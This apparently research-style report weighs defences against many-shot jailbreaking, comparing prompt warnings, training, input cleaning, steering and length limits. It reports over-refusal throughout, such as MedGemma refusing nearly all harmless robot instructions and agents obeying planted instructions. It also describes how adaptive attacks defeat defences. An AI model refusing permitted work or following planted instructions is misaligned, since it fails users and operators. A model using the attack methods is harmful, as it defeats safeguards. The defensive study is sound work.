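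Neither company's statement includes a measurement of how much a reminder helps. Claude users complained that Anthropic's reminder kept pulling Claude back to its standard personality, and Rivasseau treats these complaints as evidence that the reminder works. They do suggest that it changed Claude's behaviour. But by Rivasseau's account, the reminder told Claude to stay objective and watch for emotional dependence, so a change in tone is weak evidence of whether Claude would refuse a harmful request at the fiftieth turn. The published prompts also apply only to Claude's website and apps, while the standard many-shot attack uses the API.

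## What do warnings cost in usefulness?

Anil and colleagues measured how well their two warnings stopped the attack, but left the effect on ordinary requests to future work. The closest measurements come from four studies published in 2026, which cover an opening system prompt, Self-Reminder, SafeEnd and a one-line reminder for agents. None tested Anthropic's wording or put a warning around a long block of legitimate examples.

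A warning may make a model refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal, or answer them less well. The model may also do worse on prompts that legitimately contain many examples. The added text uses tokens and time even if it doesn't change the answer.

### Refusing harmless requests

Most everyday questions give a model no reason to refuse, so over-refusal tests use harmless requests that look harmful. XSTest has 250 of these, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a running Python process, and 200 unsafe requests for contrast. OR-Bench uses a language model to turn harmful requests into about 80,000 harmless ones that still sound suspicious. Its hard subset, OR-Bench-Hard, contains about 1,000 that several leading models refused. In both tests, the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

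Lowet and Kurzeja ran both tests on Qwen3.5-4B and counted each partial refusal as half a refusal. The rates with a system prompt are calculated from the differences they report. Chen and colleagues tested SafeEnd on XSTest and on OKTest, a set of everyday questions.

| Safety text | Model | Test | Over-refusal without it | Over-refusal with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short system prompt | Qwen3.5-4B | XSTest | 5.0% | 10.3% |
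| Summary of Claude's constitution | Qwen3.5-4B | XSTest | 5.0% | 13.0% |
| SafeEnd | Llama-3.1-8B | XSTest | 9.0% | 9.2% |
| SafeEnd | Llama-3.1-8B | OKTest | 8.0% | 8.4% |
| SafeEnd | Qwen2.5-7B | XSTest | 19.3% | 19.7% |
| SafeEnd | Qwen2.5-7B | OKTest | 1.6% | 3.2% |

The short system prompt doubled over-refusal, although the margin of error is wide (5.3 points, plus or minus 4.3). This happened even though the prompt ended with an instruction to help with legitimate requests, so the similar clause in Anthropic's opening warning may not prevent over-refusal either. Over-refusal also differed little among Lowet and Kurzeja's 20 versions of each prompt, which suggests better wording may not help much.

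The increase in refusals from SafeEnd on XSTest is almost too small to measure. One extra refusal among 250 requests adds 0.4 points, so Llama's rise of 0.2 points amounts to half a request, unless the rates are averages over several runs. On OKTest, Qwen's refusal rate doubled, but from a very low level.

OR-Bench-Hard shows how much the choice of test matters. Without any safety text, Qwen3.5-4B scored 5.0% on XSTest and 76.4% on OR-Bench-Hard. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the model refuses ordinary users, because both tests consist of borderline requests. If a warning changes only the answers to borderline requests, then

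extra refusals in real traffic = share of borderline requests · rise on the benchmark

A rise of 5.3 points on borderline requests would mean a rise of about 0.5 points across real traffic if one request in ten were borderline, and about 0.05 points if one in a hundred were. A medical or security service would presumably get a larger share of borderline requests than a recipe site.

### One model that stopped working

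A warning can affect much more than borderline requests. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 72 models control of a simulated robot in a hospital room. They sent each model 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm, and 270 harmless ones with similar wording. They then added Self-Reminder for the 17 models that had violated medical ethics in more than 80% of the harmful cases.

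The average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. Over-refusal rose in nine models, fell in seven and stayed the same in one, and the overall change was not statistically significant. But in MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, over-refusal rose from 7.0% to 96.3%, or from about 19 of the 270 harmless instructions to 260.

The significance test gives little weight to a failure as severe as MedGemma's 89-point rise. It ranks the changes by size, so the rise would count the same if it were much smaller but still the largest. In a plain average over the 17 models, MedGemma alone would add more than five points. A provider runs a single model, so it has to test the warning on that model.

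With the reminder, MedGemma refused nearly all the harmless instructions but still responded badly to most of the harmful ones. All 17 models, including MedGemma, still violated medical ethics in at least 71.9% of the harmful cases. The refusal and violation rates come from different scoring instructions, which may explain part of this, but the extra text seems more likely to have confused MedGemma than to have made it more careful.

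Of the four studies, this one has the prompt layout most like Anthropic's, with safety reminders at both ends. A description of the room and the robot's skills sits between them, where a many-shot attack would have its examples. But Nakao and Takemoto chose the 17 models for their poor safety, and most providers would be adding a warning to a much safer model.

Some better models already refuse too much. Without any reminder, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of the harmless robot instructions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 25.9%, compared with an average of 11.9% for all 72 models. Among the seven Claude models, those with fewer violations generally refused more harmless instructions. A warning might make such a model refuse even more of them, though the study did not test this.

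The largest over-refusal effect in an ordinary chat setting is still the 32-point drop in full compliance that Miah and colleagues found with reminders in every message. Published losses therefore range from a fraction of a point to about 30 points, depending on the warning text, the model and the test.

### Answering less well

A model can answer every question and still do worse. Lowet and Kurzeja checked this with four standard tests on Qwen3.5-4B.

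| Test | No system prompt | Change with short prompt | Change with constitution summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.8% | +0.1 | −1.7 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 96.2% | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| Programming (BigCodeBench) | 45.8% | −1.4 | −0.9 |
| Calling software tools (BFCL) | 78.3% | −1.4 | −6.7 |

Only the last figure in the table is outside its margin of error (1.9 points). The long summary of Claude's constitution contains nothing useful about how to format a tool call, so it may have distracted a small model from the tool descriptions. The short prompt left all four scores within the margin of error but doubled refusals on XSTest, so a provider that checked only the test scores would have concluded that the prompt did not make the model less useful.

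Chen and colleagues ran seven tests on each of four models and found that SafeEnd lowered every score by 0.1 to 0.7 points. Their version of In-Context Defense lowered scores by 0.2 to 1.5 points, and their version of Goal Prioritization lowered them by 0.3 to 2.8 points.

The SafeEnd drops are small enough to ignore in practice, but it is odd that none of the 28 scores rose, since chance should have raised some of them if the example had no real effect. A tiny but consistent harmful effect could explain this if the tests had very little random noise. Other figures in the paper conflict with each other, so the exact sizes of the drops are less reliable than the general finding that they are small.

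Benchmarks of this kind also miss changes in tone. In Nakao and Takemoto's study, for example, a reply that follows a harmless instruction but adds needless ethical warnings scores 2 on a five-point scale of unhelpfulness, and only replies that score 4 or 5 count as over-refusals. A prompt warning could therefore make every answer preachy without changing the over-refusal rate. Some Claude users blamed changes in tone on Anthropic's long-conversation reminder, but their complaints come from people annoyed enough to write and don't show how many users noticed a change or how many preferred it.

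### Prompts that contain many examples for a good reason

Developers often put dozens or hundreds of examples in a prompt to teach a model a task, such as sorting customer complaints by department. Such a prompt has the same structure as a many-shot attack, and Anil and colleagues found that performance on harmless tasks follows the same kind of power law as the attack. A warning that made the model distrust all examples would stop the attack, but it would also stop the model from learning to sort complaints.

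Anthropic's two warnings mention tricks and the model's principles but not examples, which should limit the loss of usefulness. Sorting complaints, for instance, doesn't conflict with the model's principles. Content moderation is more likely to suffer, because a moderator's prompt might contain 200 correctly labelled abusive comments, followed by another for the model to label. A model that has just read a warning about tricks could easily mistake this for an attack.

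The closing warning may also change the format of the answer. After 200 examples in which a one-word label follows each comment, the model has a strong pattern to continue, but the warning puts an unrelated sentence between the last comment and its label. If the model then answers with a polite paragraph, a program that expects one word will fail, even if the paragraph contains the right label. This worry is reasonable because Cobbina and Zhou found that text after a question can change many answers, although they moved worked examples, not warnings.

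Chen and colleagues come closest to testing long legitimate prompts. Two of their seven tests, Loong and LongBench v2, use questions about long documents, and SafeEnd lowered scores on them by 0.2 to 0.7 points. Long documents fill the context but don't teach the model a pattern, so this result is weak evidence about prompts with many examples.

Testing directly whether the warnings make a model less useful would take little effort. The test would run a few harmless tasks, including content moderation, with 8 to 256 examples each. It would compare results with no added text, with each warning alone and with both, measuring accuracy, refusals and the share of answers in the right format. If accuracy rose more slowly with the number of examples when the warnings were present, that would suggest they weaken learning from examples in general, which the attack-success figures cannot show.

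### Tokens and delay

The added text itself takes very little compute to process. Anthropic's two warnings total 73 words, or roughly 100 tokens. That is about 0.14% of a 70,000-token attack, though it may be several times the length of an ordinary short question. A provider that added them to a million requests would process about 100 million extra tokens, or 7.7 billion if it added the 7,700-token constitution summary instead.

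Chen and colleagues timed several defences on Llama-3.1-8B with a 64-shot prompt.

| Defence | Added time per request |
|---|---|
| SafeEnd (one refusal) | 0.05 seconds |
| In-Context Defense (ten safety examples) | 0.3 seconds |
| Perplexity filter (a second pass that checks for unusual text) | 0.9 seconds |
| Goal Prioritization (five candidate replies, then a ranking) | 7.5 seconds |

A 100-token warning should add a delay between the first two, since it is longer than SafeEnd's example and probably shorter than ten of them. Few users would notice it.

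If a provider decides to add a warning only after the model has processed the prompt, the warning's position affects the delay. The model processes text from left to right, so adding a warning at the start changes the computation for every token after it, and the model has to process the whole prompt again. A warning at the end requires computation only for its own tokens. The difference is large for a 70,000-token prompt, which gives providers a practical reason to put the warning at the end, in addition to the evidence that safety text works better there.

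### A reminder for agents

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, tested both the benefit and the cost of reminders for agents. In one experiment they collected 111 cases in which an agent had obeyed an instruction that an attacker planted in something the agent read, such as a message or document. They went back to the moment before the harmful action, added a one-line reminder as a user message and let the model continue. They counted a success only if the agent dropped the attacker's action and continued the user's task. The reminder achieved this in 52% of cases with Qwen3-14B, 47% with Qwen3-32B and 20% with Qwen3-30B-A3B.

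Wang and colleagues also added the reminder in 32 cases with no attack, using Qwen3-14B. The agent still made a tool call in all 32 and chose the same function as before in 30 (94%). They conclude that an agent could safely be given this reminder all the time, but 32 cases are too few to be sure. The 95% interval is 89–100% for keeping the tool call and 80–98% for choosing the same function. An agent that picked a different function at even 5% of its steps could go wrong quite often in a 20-step task. The experiment also measured only the next action, not whether the agent finished the task.

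This setting differs considerably from many-shot jailbreaking, where the user is the attacker and the only good outcome is a refusal. Here the user was innocent, the attack was one planted instruction, and the agent could ignore it and still do something useful.

Wang and colleagues' main experiments are more relevant to the choice between constant and occasional reminders. Their system, DART, monitors the model's activations and adds a reminder when they have shifted far enough in a direction associated with attacks. The experiments compare DART with ToolShield, an earlier defence that constantly keeps general safety guidance in the context. The attacks tested split a harmful task into several requests that each look acceptable. The figures are averages over six models.

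| Defence | Attack success | Harmless tasks not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% |
| ToolShield (always on) | 55% | 91% |
| DART (triggered) | 25% | 85% |

The triggered reminder stopped more attacks than the constant guidance, but it also reduced usefulness more, even though most harmless tasks never triggered it. The monitor raised a false alarm in 12% of harmless tasks, and the share of tasks refused rose by 8 points, so roughly two-thirds of false alarms led to a refusal. On another set of attacks, where the monitor raised no false alarms, the reminder did not reduce usefulness.

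The wording of the reminders probably explains why false alarms did so much harm. For attacks split over several requests, the reminder says that the conversation is heading towards an unsafe outcome and tells the agent to refuse the task and say it cannot help. A model that follows this instruction will refuse even when the alarm is false. For planted instructions, the reminder tells the agent to treat the suspicious text as data, so it can still continue the user's task. Anthropic's warnings are closer to the second kind, because they leave the decision to the model.

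Wang and colleagues also found that a reminder can make an attack more successful. DART's reminder quotes the suspicious text, and some small models followed the quoted instruction instead of avoiding it. In one data-theft test, the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B rose from 33% to 87%, which would be from 5 to 13 of the 15 cases. A warning with fixed wording can't fail this way, because it doesn't repeat anything the attacker wrote.

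### Should every request get the warning?

A simple calculation shows what a provider gains by adding the warning only to suspicious requests. Suppose that A attacks and H harmless requests arrive. The warning reaches a share d of the attacks and a share f of the harmless requests. It cuts attack success from s₀ to s₁, and it makes the model refuse a share r of the harmless requests that carry it. Then

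attacks stopped = A · d · (s₀ − s₁)

harmless requests wrongly refused = H · f · r

Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 requests are attacks, that r is 0.5%, and that a detector catches 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless requests. These figures are assumptions. The attack success rates, 61% without the warning and 2% with it, were measured in Anthropic's test.

| When the provider adds the warning | Attacks stopped | Harmless requests wrongly refused | Wrong refusals per attack stopped |
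|---|---|---|---|
| To every request | 59 | 5,000 | 85 |
| When the detector fires | 53 | 50 | 1 |

The detector lets six more attacks through but prevents about 4,950 wrong refusals, or some 840 for each extra attack. That seems a good trade for most kinds of harm. It might not be for help with a biological weapon, and a provider could reasonably decide to warn on every request that touches on such a subject.

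The tradeoff also depends on how common attacks are. If 10,000 of the million requests were attacks, constant warnings would stop 590 more of them than triggered warnings would, with about eight extra wrong refusals for each additional attack stopped. A service under heavy attack therefore has more reason to keep the warning on all the time.

The weakest assumption is that the model refuses harmless requests that set off the detector no more often than other harmless requests. Whatever sets off the detector probably makes the model more likely to refuse too. If the model refused two thirds of these requests, as happened with DART's strongly worded reminder, the triggered policy would produce about 6,700 wrong refusals, more than warning everybody would. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the two policies produce the same number of wrong refusals when the model refuses half of the flagged harmless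 requests. A triggered warning should therefore be mild enough that the model can still decide whether to answer.

The same people would also get the false alarms repeatedly. In tests on Qwen3-8B, Wang and colleagues found that their monitor flagged 98% of planted instructions with a harmless goal and 100% of those with a malicious one, so it mostly detected the form of an attack rather than the harm. A detector for many-shot attacks that worked the same way would flag the content moderator's 200 examples every time, while most users would never see a warning.

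A detector also adds delay. DART's monitor added 0.14 to 0.56 seconds per step, more than SafeEnd's refusal did, because Wang and colleagues had the model read the context a second time. They estimate that a provider could avoid nearly all of this delay by taking the measurements during the model's normal reading.

For many-shot attacks, a provider might not need such a detector, because the attack has to be long. Against Claude 2.0, even 16 examples, or about 5,400 tokens, seldom worked. A provider could add the warning to every prompt above 5,000 tokens. If 5% of harmless requests and all 100 attacks are that long, this rule stops all 59 attacks that the warning can stop and wrongly refuses about 250 requests. The rule would not affect short jailbreaks, and all the loss of usefulness would fall on people who use long documents or many examples, for whom the effect of a warning is least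 certain.

All of these choices depend on r, and the standard tests are too small to measure it at the level that matters. On XSTest's 250 requests, a rise of 0.5 percentage points is about one extra refusal. A provider could get a better estimate by running 10,000 ordinary requests with and without the warning and comparing the answers. If r is 0.5%, this should produce about 50 extra refusals. The sample would need enough long prompts to estimate r separately for them.

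## Do warnings hold against attackers who adapt, and how do they compare with other defences?

Anthropic measured its 2% attack success rate with fixed prompts, but a real attacker who gets a refusal can change the prompt and try again. Experiments with other prompt defences suggest that adapting the attack can greatly weaken a defence. In one experiment, example refusals stopped every attack on a small model, but only 7% of attacks when the researchers prepared them with the refusals in place.

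Training a model to resist many-shot attacks has given better results, at least on one small model, but it requires access to the model's weights.

### Why a fixed attack overstates protection

A defence is supposed to work against every attack, so its real strength is its performance against the worst one. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, put this in terms of D(A), the defence rate against an attack A. For any attack A that a researcher happens to test,

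protection = lowest D over all possible attacks ≤ D(A)

A defence rate of 98% against one attack is an upper limit on protection against attackers who adapt. The true rate could be 97% or 5%, and the test can't distinguish between them.

The limit applies to an attacker who is free to choose any attack. Many attackers copy a prompt from the internet and give up if it fails, so a test with fixed prompts may be quite accurate for them. But once somebody publishes a prompt that gets past the warning, they can use an adapted attack too. A warning may therefore work well at first and then become less effective, even if the model does not change.

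Keeping the warning's wording secret helps only a little, because an attacker can tell from the model's replies whether each change improved the attack. Kim and colleagues point out that attacks prepared on one model often work on others, so an attacker can practise on an open model with a similar warning.

### A rule with one forbidden word

Kim and colleagues tested several defences on a deliberately trivial rule that the model must never write the word "purple". A text search can check every reply, so the result doesn't depend on a harm classifier. They collected 3,552 questions that invite the word and trained three models with about 7 billion parameters each to avoid it. The trained models avoided it on all 285 test questions.

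They then added a version of In-Context Defense, with four questions about purple, each followed by a refusal, and attacked the models with character strings found by automated search. The table shows how often the models avoided the word "purple".

| Model | Ordinary questions | Attack prepared without the refusals | Best adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Vicuna | 100% | 100% | 6.7% |
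| Llama-2-chat | 100% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

On two of the models, the refusals failed even against an attack that was not adapted to them. Vicuna is more instructive because the second column alone would suggest a perfect defence. Two other input defences, one that rewords the prompt and one that rejects unusual text, showed the same pattern on all three models, stopping nearly every attack at first but only 0% to 38% of the adapted ones.

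These results are more useful as a caution about test methods than as an estimate of how well Anthropic's warnings would hold. The models are small and old, and the attacker had full knowledge of the system, including the weights. The defence also placed refusals at the start of the prompt, where safety text has generally worked worst. When Xiong and colleagues let an attack adapt to safety text written in natural language, the text held up far better after the request than before it. An adapted attack might therefore weaken Anthropic's closing line less than it weakened the refusals in the purple test, although it would probably still have some effect.

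One defence did enforce the ban on the word "purple" perfectly. It checked the finished reply and blocked it if the word appeared, so a clever prompt couldn't help the attacker. For real harms, however, a filter can be no more accurate than its definition of harm. When Kim and colleagues used the HarmBench classifier to filter answers to a harmless reading test, it rejected 64% of one model's answers.

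### An attacker who refines requests

Lowet and Kurzeja give more recent evidence, from 2026, on the system prompts they tested with Qwen3.5-4B. One of their attacks tried up to 75 random variants of each request. Another used a second language model to refine the request in response to the target's replies, with up to 15 tries. They compared the prompts with steering and adapters, two kinds of defence that change the model's internal computations. These are the attack success rates, calculated from the differences they report:

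| Defence | Random variants | Refined requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 44% |
| Short safety prompt | 16% | 26% |
| Summary of Claude's constitution | 32% | 19% |
| Refusal steering | 24% | 4% |
| Adapter (average of three training runs) | 13% | 3% |

The short prompt did about as well as the other defences against random variants. When the attacker refined the requests, the prompt cut successful attacks by only about two fifths, while steering and the adapter cut them by more than nine tenths. The number of tries doesn't explain the difference, because the attacker who refined requests had fewer tries.

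Lowet and Kurzeja suggest that system prompts may be more vulnerable to adaptive attacks. That fits the figures, but the two attacks also produce different kinds of text. Random variants are often garbled, while refined requests are fluent, and a prompt might be better at making a model refuse garbled text. A cleaner test would replay the requests refined against the unprotected model, unchanged, on the model with the prompt. If they mostly failed while requests refined against the model with the prompt succeeded, adaptation would be the cause.

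Multi-turn attacks remain a problem for all of these defences. The prompts had almost no effect on them. With the adapter, the average attack success rate was 75% for Crescendo and 59% for ActorAttack, compared with 91% and 88% with steering.

### What each alternative changes

The alternatives act at different points between the user's text and the reply, and this largely determines who can use them.

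| Defence | What it changes | What the defender has to control |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The text around the user's input | The prompt |
| Input cleaning | Markers inside the user's input | The prompt |
| Length limit | How much the user can send | The prompt |
| Fine-tuning | The model's parameters | The weights |
| Adapter | A small set of added parameters | The weights, or the servers that run the model |
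| Steering | The activations while the model runs | The servers that run the model |

### Training the model on attacks

In tests by Anil and colleagues, neither ordinary safety training (supervised or reinforcement learning) nor training on many-shot prompts lowered the exponent. Schaeffer, a co-author, said fine-tuning "merely increased the necessary number of shots".

Ackerman and Panickssery got a different result a year later, although Panickssery had also worked on the earlier paper. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 conversations, some of them many-shot attacks with 8 to 65 examples. Each attack ended with the reply the model should give, such as a refusal. The rest were harmless conversations and number puzzles, included to preserve the model's ordinary abilities.

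The tests used three sets of harmful questions, two of which came from sources not used in training, and a set designed to make the model insult the user. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo judged 100 replies for each set. Each prompt had 48 examples, except those in the third set, which had 28. The table gives the average share of inappropriate replies.

| Test set | Untrained | Untrained, cleaned input | Trained | Trained, cleaned input |
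|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions 1 | 45% | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Harmful questions 2 | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful questions 3 | 21.5% | 0% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Insults | 96.5% | 63.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The training also reduced how much extra examples helped the attacker. Ackerman and Panickssery measured this as a slope, the change in the logarithm of the model's resistance each time the number of examples doubles. On the first set of questions, the slope was −0.011 after training, compared with −0.022 for the untrained model with cleaned input. On the other three sets, it was between +0.001 and +0.010 after training, so extra examples no longer helped the attacker within the tested range.

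The results conflict with Anthropic's only on targeted training, because ordinary safety training did not specifically address many-shot attacks. Ackerman and Panickssery think their targeted training worked because half of the training attacks used makeshift labels for the two speakers instead of the model's real markers. They report that without those examples, the trained model did not generalise beyond its training set.

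This is plausible, but the experiments also differed in other ways. An 8-billion-parameter model probably learns more slowly from examples than Claude 2.0 did, which makes it easier to protect. The tests also used prompts about as long as those in training, whereas Anthropic was concerned about much longer prompts.

Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the attack would begin to work on the trained model at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, for the first set of questions. They find this reassuring because they put the model's context window at 8,192 tokens. But *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* reports tests of Llama-3.1-8B at about 128,000 tokens, so a 32,000-token prompt would fit easily. The estimate is also very rough, since the margin of error on the slope allows anything from about 200 to 2,200 examples at the threshold they assume. The curves for the other three sets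 are flatter, which is more encouraging if they stay flat as examples are added.

Trained models need adaptive tests as much as warnings do. In the purple experiment, Kim and colleagues also trained their models on attack strings. The trained models resisted new strings of the same kind 100% of the time, but only 0% to 9% of the time when the researchers prepared strings against the trained models themselves. On one model, the search for these strings took more than four times as many steps as before training, so training did make the attack harder. Ackerman and Panickssery tested their trained model on new questions and randomly chosen labels, but not against an attacker who adapted to it.

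### Cleaning the input

A standard many-shot prompt copies the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, so that the invented dialogue looks like real conversation history. Input cleaning strips those markers from whatever the user sends. The attacker then has to use makeshift labels, and the model can detect that the whole dialogue came from the user.

With cleaned input, the untrained Llama model gave almost no inappropriate answers to the harmful questions, but it still insulted the user in about two thirds of the tests. Anil and colleagues had earlier tried a similar change on Claude 2.0, replacing the usual labels, but the slope stayed about the same and the attack became no weaker.

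Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that input cleaning worked partly because their model was weak and had trouble recognising the makeshift labels as a dialogue. If so, cleaning will protect less as models improve, because better models will recognise unfamiliar formats more easily. Cleaning is still sensible, since it takes little effort and ordinary users have no reason to type a model's special markers.

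Combining cleaning with training barely changed the reply counts, because cleaning or training alone had already brought each count close to zero. On three of the four sets, the combination made harmful answers slightly less likely than either measure did alone. It also helps in practice, because training can cover the insults that cleaning missed, while cleaning limits the formats an attacker can use.

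The trained model also kept its ability to learn from harmless examples. Ackerman and Panickssery tested this with a puzzle that gives the model up to 64 examples and no instructions. The model has to work out how to turn a string of ones and zeros into the words "odds" and "evens". It performed essentially the same before and after training, which weakens the worry that any defence that flattens the curve must also damage useful learning. But a single puzzle is a narrow test, and the training set included number puzzles specifically to preserve this ability. The content moderator's prompt, with its 200 labelled examples of abuse, would be a harder test because it resembles the attacks the model learned to resist.

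The trained model refused fewer harmless requests than before, and its score on a test of general conversation fell only from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10, which could easily be chance. But in long ordinary conversations, both judges preferred the untrained model's replies by more than two to one. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to a change in style and expect more varied training conversations to help.

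### Adapters and steering

Steering adds a fixed direction to the model's activations at every token:

h → h + α·v

Here h is the activation, v is the direction and α is the strength. Lowet and Kurzeja calculated a refusal direction from the average difference between the model's activations on harmful requests it refuses and on harmless requests it answers.

Their adapters change the parameters instead. An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a large matrix of weights W, so it needs very few parameters of its own. They trained one adapter on about 18,000 stories and advice conversations based on Claude's constitution, and a second on similar documents about careful practical work, with no ethical content. They then subtracted the second from the first:

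W → W + α·(B₁A₁ − B₂A₂)

The subtraction is meant to remove what the model picked up from the style of the documents and leave only the values. The training documents deliberately contained no harmful requests or jailbreaks, because an earlier version trained on examples of jailbreaks had generalised poorly to new ones.

Both methods act on every token, so the defence stays close however long the context grows. This is probably why they remained effective in the padding experiment while the system prompts did not. The operator can also raise α only for a user who seems suspicious, just as a provider might add a warning only when a detector fires.

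Steering and the subtracted adapters have fairly large side effects. They raised over-refusal by about 10 to 18 points, more than the prompts did. Lowet and Kurzeja describe the overall side effects as moderate, but with the kind of adapter in the table above, the average score on a programming test fell from 46% to 25%. A company that sells a coding assistant would be unlikely to accept the adapter at that strength. Steering lowered the score by only about two points.

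Lowet and Kurzeja did not test many-shot attacks, so it is also uncertain whether either method would stop one. Ackerman and Panickssery tried steering against them, using directions meant to help the model distinguish the user's text from its own. These directions had no effect at low strength, and at high strength they disrupted ordinary learning from examples along with the attack. A refusal direction might do better, but good results against other jailbreaks in a padded context don't establish that.

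Lowet and Kurzeja also did not test attacks designed against the adapter with full access to the model. They left these out because they assume the provider runs the model on its own servers. The attacks that refined requests or conversations did adapt to the model's replies, so this evidence is still better than a test with fixed prompts.

### Shorter contexts

Anil and colleagues say that limiting the context window is the simplest way to prevent many-shot jailbreaking entirely. They don't recommend it, because users would lose the benefits of long inputs.

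A limit on prompt length would have to be very low, since attacks of just over 5,000 tokens sometimes worked on Claude 2.0. A limit of that size would rule out long reports, large programs, most agent work and the harmless many-example prompts that developers use to teach a model a task. Attacks also tend to need fewer examples on larger models, so the limit would have to shrink as models grew.

A short context window doesn't stop every version of the attack. Llama 2's window held only 4,096 tokens, yet around 128 examples were enough to make it give malign answers to yes-or-no personality questions, because examples of that kind are short enough to fit. Capping the window is more useful against requests for detailed instructions, where each example is longer.

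A provider could limit length more selectively, for instance by allowing long inputs only from customers it has checked. Businesses would keep most of the benefit of long inputs, but a student with a new account could not submit a long document.

### Defending a model that belongs to someone else

A company that builds a product on another company's model usually can't retrain the model or change its activations, but it can quickly add a warning to its own prompt template. It could also clean the input or limit its length, but attackers can still use other labels after cleaning, and a length limit restricts every user with a long document.

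For the model's developer, the advantage of a warning over retraining is speed. Ackerman and Panickssery used a small training run, but a developer that changes the weights of a widely used model has to check that nothing else has changed, including its programming ability and tone. A warning needs testing too, as MedGemma's collapse in the robot study showed, but the developer can try it on a fraction of traffic and remove it within minutes if it causes trouble.

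The same speed could help against attackers who adapt. Vicuna's refusals in the purple test held until the researchers prepared the attack again against them. A provider that changes its warning regularly might force attackers to repeat that work each time, whereas a fine-tuned model stays the same until the next release. This would fail if a prompt that beats one warning usually beats the others. A provider could check by testing successful attacks against several wordings.
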